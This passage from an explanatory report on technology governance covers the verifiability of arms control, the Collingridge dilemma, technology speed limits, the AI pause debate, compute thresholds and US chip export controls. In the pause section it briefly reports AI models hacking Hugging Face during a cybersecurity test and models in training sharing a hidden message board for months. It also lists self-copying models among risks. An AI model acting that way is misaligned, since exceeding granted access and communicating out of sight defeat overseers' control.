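| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with close inspections or a narrow scope | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. One agreement, with serious flaws |

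Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right group the "dead zone". For example, talks to ban anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American military satellites.

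Nuclear technology is easier to limit, although it is dual-use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear facilities. Vaynman and Volpe think states could accept these inspections because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or air bases. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they didn't mention a wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they weren't building a bomb.

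Others explain the treaty by the interests of the great powers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of research that applies nuclear history to AI, describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other's weapons. Both then wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology had failed because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve America's lead. This argument concerns why the great powers wanted the treaty, so it is compatible with the earlier explanation of why other states could tolerate its inspections. The treaty also let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so it required much less of the strongest countries.

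The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, is the only agreement in the dead zone. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the leak only in 1992. The game predicts this kind of cheating, because the chance of detection was probably far below one half.

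The United States had a similar opportunity to cheat but, as far as anyone knows, didn't take it. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and cheap biological weapons would mainly have helped weaker countries. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, partly because inspections might have exposed its biodefence work and its drug companies' trade secrets.

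### How much the coding can show

Vaynman and Volpe's ratings depend on judgement. They instruct the researcher to weigh several features and then choose high or low, without giving a formula. As with Frieden and Silve's railways, knowing the outcome may influence the rating, and this would be hard to avoid because nearly any missile expert would already know about SALT.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that rockets became easier to limit around 1970, when the Soviet Union was putting military missiles in underground silos while still launching spacecraft from open pads. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. The silos and the better satellites came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more, or whether either would have been enough alone.

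The dead zone also contains only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which hardly any government can have wanted to ban. To their credit, Vaynman and Volpe left out semiconductors, electricity and other technologies that aren't weapons in themselves. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and made their theory look stronger, even though states had little reason to limit them.

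Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from the outside, so inspectors would have to examine how they work inside. States will not want to allow this, because it would reveal methods used in many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to limit what states do with AI instead of which systems they have. But other states could then respond only after the damage is done, which might be tolerable for a power cut but much less so for an engineered pandemic.

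This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies. It also depends on what inspectors would need to see. Counting the chips in a data centre, for example, might reveal less than examining the models that run on them.

### Agreements under pressure

An agreement can also end because circumstances change. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) that this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. The treaty had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, so both had accepted that level of exposure for a time.

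The war in Ukraine changed that. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he complained that the West wanted to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. He had other reasons to put pressure on the United States, but the danger he complained about is the one Coe and Vaynman describe.

The American decision fits their theory less well. Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits after it expired, and satellites could have checked at least some of them. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his government called for a new kind of arms control that included China. (The association campaigns for disarmament and is very critical of Trump.) China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than America's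 or Russia's, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set out no steps toward limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's build-up, and that this would be hard for him. In Coe and Vaynman's model, how the two sides divide the gains from a deal doesn't affect whether they can reach one, but real governments can argue about the division for decades.

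Bad relations don't always prevent agreements, though. Egel and Vaynman point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still violating earlier treaties.

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which are cheap and easy to hide. The treaty relies mostly on members' own reports, yet more than 160 states have joined, though the United States, Russia and China never did. This wide membership is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory if mines mattered so little to most members that cheating would have gained them almost nothing.

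The invasion of Ukraine made anti-personnel mines much more valuable to Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership. The five countries left because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined the treaty, so better inspections would not have kept them in. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay.

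### Weapons that states are ashamed to use

Other scholars think this approach leaves out morality. Nina Tannenwald argues in her 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* that American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a decent country doesn't use. The United States didn't use them in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq, although it was fighting countries that had none. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain American restraint in the first years after 1945, when no other country had the bomb. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they needed to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. This is strong evidence that the taboo existed, because both men wanted more freedom to use the bomb.

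Richard Price makes a similar argument about poison gas in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Gas can be useful in war, and it isn't obviously crueller than burning or shelling people. Price traces the special horror of gas partly to an 1899 declaration against gas shells and to the idea that civilised countries don't use it. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas but didn't use it against each other on the battlefield. Price has also written about the campaign against landmines, in which private groups persuaded governments to treat an ordinary weapon as shameful.

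Germany and Britain may have held back from using gas against each other in the Second World War because each feared the other's gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, mostly against people who couldn't respond in kind. Syria's government has used it more recently. Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's attacks did not lead many other countries to use chemical weapons, which suggests that the norm against them survived. But most countries had no war in which gas would have helped them much.

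American leaders had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam. They had to consider how the Soviet Union and China would respond, and whether there were suitable targets. In an experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. For many of them, the aversion to using nuclear weapons was weaker than the word "taboo" implies, although a president who has to give the order may feel it more strongly.

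Taboos have also restrained the use of weapons much more than their possession. Several of the states with nuclear weapons are building more. Coe and Vaynman's theory is mostly about possession, so it and the taboo explanation can both be right about much of the history. But their theory can also explain restraint in using nuclear weapons. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion over a city, and when detection is certain, their game predicts restraint whenever other countries would punish the attacker. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 fits both explanations too, because it expressed a moral judgement and banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which was easier to see than their manufacture.

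### Telling a taboo from a calculation

The most informative cases would be states that believed a weapon would help them a lot and didn't expect to be caught or punished for having it. If such a state still held back, a taboo would be the best explanation. American compliance with the biological weapons ban comes close, but Nixon's advisers didn't think the weapons were worth much, so it is weaker evidence of a taboo.

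Private records can also help show whether a taboo explains a state's restraint. If officials who reject a weapon talk among themselves about retaliation, cost and getting caught, the taboo probably doesn't explain much of their restraint. It probably does if they refuse to discuss the option or complain that public opinion forbids it, as Eisenhower's government did. Public statements are less useful, because governments like to give moral reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

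A new sensor that could check a weapon without exposing other secrets would test Coe and Vaynman's theory, which predicts that rivals who had refused a deal would then become willing to make one, even if nobody's moral views had changed. The sensor in the INF talks is their best example so far, but it arrived around the same time as Gorbachev, so the change in leadership could also explain the deal. A case in which the same leaders changed their minds after the technology improved would be stronger evidence.

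The landmine treaty may soon provide more evidence of how strong the norm against mines is. If only countries close to Russia leave, the threat they face is enough to explain their decision. If countries with safe borders also leave, the norm was probably weaker than Price thought. Norway's decision to stay gives his view some support, but its border with Russia is short and in the far north, so mines may be less useful there than in Finland.

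## Is it better to act early or wait for proof of harm?

Governments often have to decide whether to restrict a new technology before it has hurt anyone. By contrast, the harm from landmines was already known when governments wrote a treaty against them, because mines had been killing people for decades.

David Collingridge, a professor at Aston University in England, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." He argued that by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma, and the "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report is a version of it.

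### Why change becomes expensive

Collingridge called the second half of the problem entrenchment, and economists usually call it lock-in. A company that has built a factory can't get its money back by closing it. Workers train for jobs that last only as long as the product does. Customers arrange their lives around it, as commuters do when they buy houses they can reach only by car. Engineers set technical standards and design other products to fit it, as refrigerator makers did with CFCs. The people who profit from it can also pay for lobbyists, which they couldn't do when it was only an idea.

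Money already spent can lock in a bad choice even if nobody lobbies. Suppose two designs of power station each cost $10 billion, and the first will do $6 billion of harm over its lifetime while the second will do none. Anyone who knew this beforehand would choose the second. But if people discover the harm only after building the first, replacing it would cost another $10 billion to avoid $6 billion of harm, so a sensible government would keep it running.

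Collingridge thought some technologies were much more prone to lock-in than others, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The warning signs are long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Forecasts can make lock-in worse. For example, energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, people use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast then seems to have been right. Competition can also narrow the choice, because firms that all expect the same future try to reach it faster and stop looking for alternatives.

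Knowledge doesn't always improve with time either. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe" problem, in which a few experts dominate a field. It is named after Robert Kehoe, the industry-funded scientist who defended leaded petrol. When one side controls the research, the public may learn very little by waiting for proof.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. He wanted societies to favour technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct, such as many small power stations instead of a few huge ones, even though this means giving up some economies of scale.

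### How often control catches up

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the dilemma's strictest form too pessimistic. Regulators usually acted late, for instance after millions of polluting cars were already on the road, but they often reduced the harm later. Tighter controls on American coal plants helped cut estimated annual deaths from their pollution from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

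A new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Anyone who knows what exhaust fumes do to the lungs can predict much of the harm from a new engine before it goes on sale. The longest and most bitter disputes were over technologies that did harm in unexpected ways, such as CFCs and pesticides that build up in animals' fat.

In nuclear power and aviation, engineers can't work out every way a disaster could happen, but a fairly small number of skilled organisations run the equipment, and almost everyone agrees that they should prevent accidents. These organisations can therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly what might go wrong.

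The article lists AI among the hard cases because the name covers many different activities, and a single rule for all of them could easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. A training threshold has a clearer target, although it can also miss dangerous models. The article also warns that catching up late counts as success only if the harm doesn't arrive as a sudden or irreversible collapse.

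### What waiting is worth

The value of waiting depends on what people will learn in the meantime. Suppose that building a technology now yields 10 if it is safe and loses 40 if it is unsafe, and that there is a 20 per cent chance it is unsafe. Waiting a year loses 1.

| Choice | Result if safe (80%) | Result if unsafe (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and build only if safe | 9 | −1 | 7 |
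| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 9 | −41 | −1 |

Waiting a year is worth 7 if the builder learns in that time whether the technology is safe. If the builder can find that out only by building it, waiting is worth −1, because the builder faces the same gamble a year later.

Most delays fall somewhere in between. If q is the chance of learning the truth during the year, waiting is worth 8q − 1, so it is better than building now whenever q is above one in eight. Even a modest chance of learning the truth can justify a delay when the possible loss is large.

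Suppose a firm bears only a quarter of the harm, so that it loses 10 when society loses 40. Building now is then worth 6 to the firm, and it gains from waiting only if q is above one-half. If q is between one-eighth and one-half, the firm would rather build even though society would be better off waiting.

The figure of 7 also depends on someone being able to act on bad news. If rivals will build the technology regardless of what anyone discovers, society faces the same gamble a year later, and waiting is again worth −1.

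### A speed limit for new technologies

So far the choice has been between building everything now and building nothing for a year. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study the options in between. They distinguish learning by doing, in which people scale a technology up and see what happens, from learning by waiting, in which they keep it at its present scale while time passes. Scaling up is risky because, in their model, nobody can reverse it, but waiting delays the benefits.

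Delay is valuable because a developer that holds back can still go ahead later, but can't undo the decision once it has gone ahead. Holding back can therefore be worthwhile even when going ahead looks slightly better on present evidence, because new evidence against going ahead may emerge in the meantime.

An adaptive speed limit caps how far a developer may scale the technology in each period. The developer pays nothing if it stays within the cap. The regulator adjusts the cap as she learns more, whether from the passage of time or from the scale the technology has already reached.

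In the illustration, suppose the regulator allows a tenth of the technology to be built in the first year. That tenth yields 1 if the technology is safe and loses 4 if it is not. The developer builds the rest if the trial goes well and stops if it does not. The average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, or 6.2 after subtracting 1 for the year's delay. If only building can reveal the danger, this is far better than building everything now (0) or building nothing for a year (−1).

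To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast she would go if she ran the technology herself with only the information she has. She doesn't know what the developer has learned or how much harm it is willing to ignore, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. In their first theorem, they prove that no other combination of taxes, subsidies and caps gives a better worst-case guarantee.

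The proof has two parts. If the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. If the developer knows more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. The model assumes that the developer is at least as willing to take risks as society is, so when it goes slower, society has good reason to want that too. On average, the result is therefore at least as good as the regulator's plan.

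The second theorem is about whether she will keep to the rule later. Other rules can give the same guarantee by adding payments to the same cap, but she may later have reason to change those payments. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain speed limit is the only rule that gives the guarantee and that she never has reason to replace. This matters because governments find it hard to bind their successors.

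These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has only one developer, so no rival can overtake it. The regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and can enforce the cap. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and errs only towards taking too much risk. A firm that goes too slowly because it fears lawsuits falls outside the model, and a cap wouldn't speed it up. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

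The theorems still hold if time makes a technology safer, for example because researchers develop a vaccine or lawmakers write new rules. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if we learn nothing from it.

### The 2023 call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the main hope was that companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. The letter did not ask them to withdraw existing products or stop all AI research.

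*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) says that more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but the companies didn't pause. The institute's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources), and at the conference they agreed on safety rules for such experiments. They were a small group, and public agencies paid for much of their work, so a pause was much easier to arrange than it would be among competing AI companies.

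Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, with hindsight, the letter "seems premature". They argue that more powerful models have not caused significant harm, and that building them has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) makes a similar argument more bluntly, pointing out that humans are still around and unemployment is only 4.3 per cent.

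But a good outcome doesn't prove that a gamble was wise. In the illustration, the technology turns out to be safe four times out of five, and each time the people who wanted to wait look foolish, even if waiting was the better choice. A fairer test is how much anyone could have learned by waiting six months in 2023. Koh and Sanguanmoo have a point here, because researchers could not have learned much about today's AI agents by studying GPT-4 for longer.

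Their verdict dates from early June 2026, however, and events that summer made it look less secure. Zvi reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The company did learn by doing, but it discovered only after the break-in that models in training had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months.

In 2024, Aguirre, who organised the 2023 letter, had already answered the argument from hindsight. He wrote that AI companies experiment until the danger is obvious and only then consider a pause, which he compared to braking when a car's front wheels are already over a cliff. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, also calls for a pause now. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone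 at about 50 per cent. He doesn't claim this figure is precise, but he expects the main disputes about AI to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

If Irving is right about that, waiting for evidence won't help much. His case for a pause depends on how likely disaster is. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster, building in the illustration is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so not building is better whatever the delay reveals. Building would become worthwhile only if safety research cut the chance below 20 per cent. People who think the risk is far smaller could accept everything Irving says about uncertainty and still want to go ahead.

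Others want the ability to pause without committing to use it yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development would be good for the world. The company expects it would use the option if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. These tools would be useful even to someone who thinks a pause today would be a mistake, because a later warning would help little if developers had no way to stop.

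A pause may also be hard to undo. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post by wolajacy (2026), argues that AI depends on investors' momentum and would be difficult to restart once that momentum was lost. The long halt in American reactor building suggests that this worry is reasonable. In the illustration, if waiting has a one-in-four chance of revealing the truth but more than an even chance of ending the technology for good, it is worth less than building now.

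### Sudden harm and decisions that can't be undone

Whether to act early on a technology or wait for proof depends largely on how its harm occurs. If the harm grows gradually with use, a small trial can reveal it while the damage is still small. Starting small is worth only −1 in the illustration if even the small version can do all the damage at once, as an escaped pandemic germ could, or if the small version looks harmless and the danger appears only at full scale.

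The answer also depends on whether people can undo the decision. If a developer could shut the technology down in time to limit the loss to 5 instead of 40, building now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, as much as waiting and learning the truth. But withdrawing a product may not undo its harm. Taking lead out of petrol, for example, could not reverse the damage to children who had already breathed it.

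A company can correct an AI chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it can't take back model weights once they are published. It is harder to tell whether dangerous capabilities will develop gradually or suddenly. If they appear first in milder forms in weaker models, developers can scale up slowly and stop when tests show trouble. OpenAI was relying on this pattern when it delayed its largest training run in the summer of 2026. If capabilities jump sharply from one model to the next, regulators will have to set the limit before anyone has seen the danger.

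## Can the spread of dangerous AI be physically controlled?

A limit on AI development is only useful if someone can enforce it. Software is easy to copy and hide, so most enforcement plans focus on the chips used to train and run AI models.

### Why governments look to chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the standard argument for controlling AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, which comes from chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but chips are physical objects. A government can find large clusters of chips because they take up big buildings and use a lot of power. It can also count the chips, measure their performance, and deny people access to them.

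Few companies can make advanced chips. One Taiwanese manufacturer produces most of the advanced chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and only a few suppliers sell the special memory the chips need and the machines that print their circuits.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. An agreement between those two countries would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips.

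### What a working regime would need

Peter Barnett thinks governments could still use this concentration to restrain AI. He says they would need to ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went there. They would also need to restrict research that undermines the threshold and let other countries check their compliance.

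People could go on using existing models. Barnett wants to stop dangerous models at the training stage because training a model takes far more chips than running it. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch every cluster large enough to run it, and a few chips might be enough.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. That probably affects how he weighs the risks, but much of his analysis is useful to people who disagree with him about a halt. A government that only wanted to slow AI down, or to require certain safety measures, would also have to know who was training which AI systems.

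Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model very broadly, including any model that could substantially help someone build a harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. He assumes that no existing model qualifies, and if he is wrong, it is already too late for the cheap version of his regime.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint much harder or impossible, and judges how reversible each would be.

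| Group | Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | They can't find the chips already sold | With difficulty |
| Hardware | They can't track newly made chips | With difficulty |
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Yes |
| Thresholds | Developers learn to train large models across many small clusters | With difficulty |
| Thresholds | Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible |
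| Thresholds | A new method needs far less training, or models gain ability by running for longer | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Limits on research fail | With difficulty |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases or steals one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone releases one that can run and copy itself without human help | Almost impossible |
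| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | With difficulty |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Yes |
| Politics | States refuse inspections | Yes |
| Politics | Nobody deters or punishes violations | Yes |
| Politics | More countries lead in AI, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |

Many of these problems make others worse. For example, if governments lose track of many chips, training across small clusters becomes a greater risk because there is more hidden hardware to use.

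Barnett rates the training of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse because nobody knows how to prove that they have deleted one. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves more along the way, so a government that destroyed them all might still fail to convince a rival that it had.

The ratings are Barnett's alone, and some are debatable. He counts a refusal of inspections as reversible because leaders may change their minds if they fear a catastrophe. But on Coe and Vaynman's theory, a state will keep refusing as long as inspections would expose its military secrets. Barnett also doesn't estimate how likely any of the 15 are, so his list is better evidence of how a regime could fail than of whether it would.

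He admits that nobody can say where the points of no return are. For example, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early and suggests steps he considers cheap, such as requiring new chips to report their location and keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably refuse inspections.

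### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year. A fixed compute threshold therefore allows more capable models every year.

Let C be the number of operations it takes to train a dangerous model today, and g the factor by which that number falls each year. After t years, training takes C/gᵗ operations. That number falls to a limit L after log(C/L)/log(g) years.

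The table assumes that a dangerous model would take 10^27 operations to train today, that governments ban training runs above 10^26, and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It gives the time until someone could train the model within that limit, in a year on 100 chips, and in a year on one chip.

| What is enough to train the model | Operations | If g is 3 | If g is 10 | If g is 60 |
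|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal training run | 10^26 | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 chips for a year | about 10^24 | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| One chip for a year | about 10^22 | 10.5 years | 5 years | 2.8 years |

At the low end of the range, governments would have most of a decade before they had to worry about small clusters. At the high end, they would have less than two years. Faster chips would shorten the times in the last two rows.

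Governments could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 10^25 in two years. If they became 60 times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to about 3 × 10^22, which two chips could reach in a little over a year. A threshold that low would cover many harmless projects.

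Thresholds have other gaps. Reasoning models can become more capable by working on a problem for longer, without further training. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if it takes so much compute that only large, monitored clusters can do it. Sastry and colleagues also warn that small specialised models may be dangerous in one field despite using little compute.

Because of this erosion, Barnett also wants to limit research, ideally only research that makes AI more capable in general. Past attempts to contain ideas are discouraging. Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their work on fission secret, with limited success, according to studies Hatz describes. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and he expects rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project too.

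Stopping research may be easier than keeping its results secret. Relatively few people can advance the most capable models, and Barnett suggests that inspectors could interview them regularly. These interviews would be of little use once AI systems could do the research themselves.

The table may also understate how effective a serious regime would be. The estimates of algorithmic progress come from years when companies were increasing their research spending and had growing clusters for testing ideas. If a ban on large training runs drove much of that money away, progress would probably slow, as Heninger argues.

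### Objections to controlling compute

Many plans for controlling chips borrow from the control of nuclear materials. Hatz collects the arguments of critics of this comparison, who point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, that governments disagree about how dangerous it is, and that AI is digital and hard to detect. The difficulty of detection is a weaker objection to controls on chips, at least while training needs a large data centre.

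Fairness is another problem. In Barnett's plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement and each would bring in its allies. Other countries would have to accept a limit set by the two furthest ahead. Hatz reports that critics have the same complaint about "club" arrangements in general, which may widen the gap between countries that have a technology and those that don't.

Sastry and colleagues support some control of compute but warn that it could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and give too much power to whoever runs it. They also disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable. They suggest exempting small-scale computing as one safeguard. That would be hard under Barnett's regime if algorithms kept improving, because regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. People who support chip controls today may therefore oppose them later,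 even if the rules still have the same purpose.

Enforcement could be dangerous too. Barnett writes that governments might, in extreme cases, have to use military force against a country that broke the agreement. Hatz summarises a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that would rely on a similar threat without a treaty. Each power would know that its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure if it tried to dominate them. This threat might deter a race, but a false alarm could start a war.

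### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in their "dead zone" of technologies that are hardest to limit. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks AI chips are a mixed case. A training cluster is as visible as a missile silo, since it needs a building, power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country could assemble compute in a crisis, and how its best laboratory works.

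Daley considers a deal more modest than Barnett's. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records, but neither would have to stop training. The early warning could still prevent a nasty surprise. But Daley doubts that a country would join if it expected a short lead in AI to become permanent, because early warning would only help its rival.

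Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make this kind of deal harder, because the tools that catch cheating can also extract secrets from harmless records. For example, a series of reports on chip use, combined with satellite pictures and hiring data, could reveal when a laboratory was about to finish a new model.

In the earlier inspection game, racing is worth 1 to each side and a deal is worth 3 − c, where c is what each side loses when inspections expose its secrets. Suppose c is 1 and the chance of catching a cheat is 0.6, which is high enough to deter cheating. The deal is then worth 2, so both sides keep it. If better analysis raises the chance of catching a cheat to 0.9 but also raises c to 2.5, the deal is worth only 0.5, and both sides would rather race.

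Going back to the older tools might not help, because neither side could stop the other from analysing records it already had. A cautious government would therefore ask at the start what its rival might learn from those records in ten years. It might then hand over less, which would make its rival more suspicious and lead it to ask for more. Opponents of the deal in both countries could point to the remaining doubt.

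To slow this cycle, Daley wants a system that reveals only what the agreement requires and lets the inspected country see what has been revealed. Cryptographic methods can already do this for a few limited tasks, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a hostile state. The system would also have to detect a forbidden run before the developer had trained and copied the model. Otherwise, it would be too late to prevent the deletion problem that Barnett describes.

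Barnett's crude fallback is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips are unpowered. That would reveal much less about how a country uses its chips, but the country would lose the use of them.

### Chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

American controls on exports to China are the only large attempt so far to restrict AI's physical inputs. They are meant to keep the United States ahead and don't limit what American companies build. They are therefore better evidence of whether governments can control chips than of whether rivals would agree to limit themselves.

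The rules have changed direction several times. The table is based on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, and notices from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on exports of advanced chips to China | Tighter |
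| October and November 2023 | More chips covered, and Chinese-owned companies in other countries need licences | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Framework sets limits for much of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The government says it won't enforce new requirements in the Diffusion Framework | Looser |
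| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| November 2025 | A rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Licences for the more powerful H200 become possible | Looser |
| November 2026 | New limits on data centres abroad | Tighter |

The Diffusion Framework was the most ambitious of these. It regulated how many chips a country could import, where they could go and how their owners had to secure them, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. One of its aims was to stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

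Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, had an interest in looser rules. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says H20 chip sales to China resumed because Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, personally lobbied President Trump. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also wanted more sales. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick to object.

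The AI industry was divided. Anthropic supported the H20 ban in April 2025 and warned that delaying the Diffusion Framework would give China time to stockpile smuggled chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them, so each company argued for the policy that suited its business.

Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, this angered Chinese officials, who then told developers not to buy the H20. They probably had other reasons too, since China has long wanted to make its own chips.

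Under the January 2026 rule, the US government considers H200 licences case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that an independent American laboratory test the chips, that sales not delay orders from American customers, and that buyers keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. It also limits shipments of a product to China to half of what the seller ships to American customers.

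That cap is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive 500,000. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a move from exclusion to managed access, and questions whether the government can enforce it.

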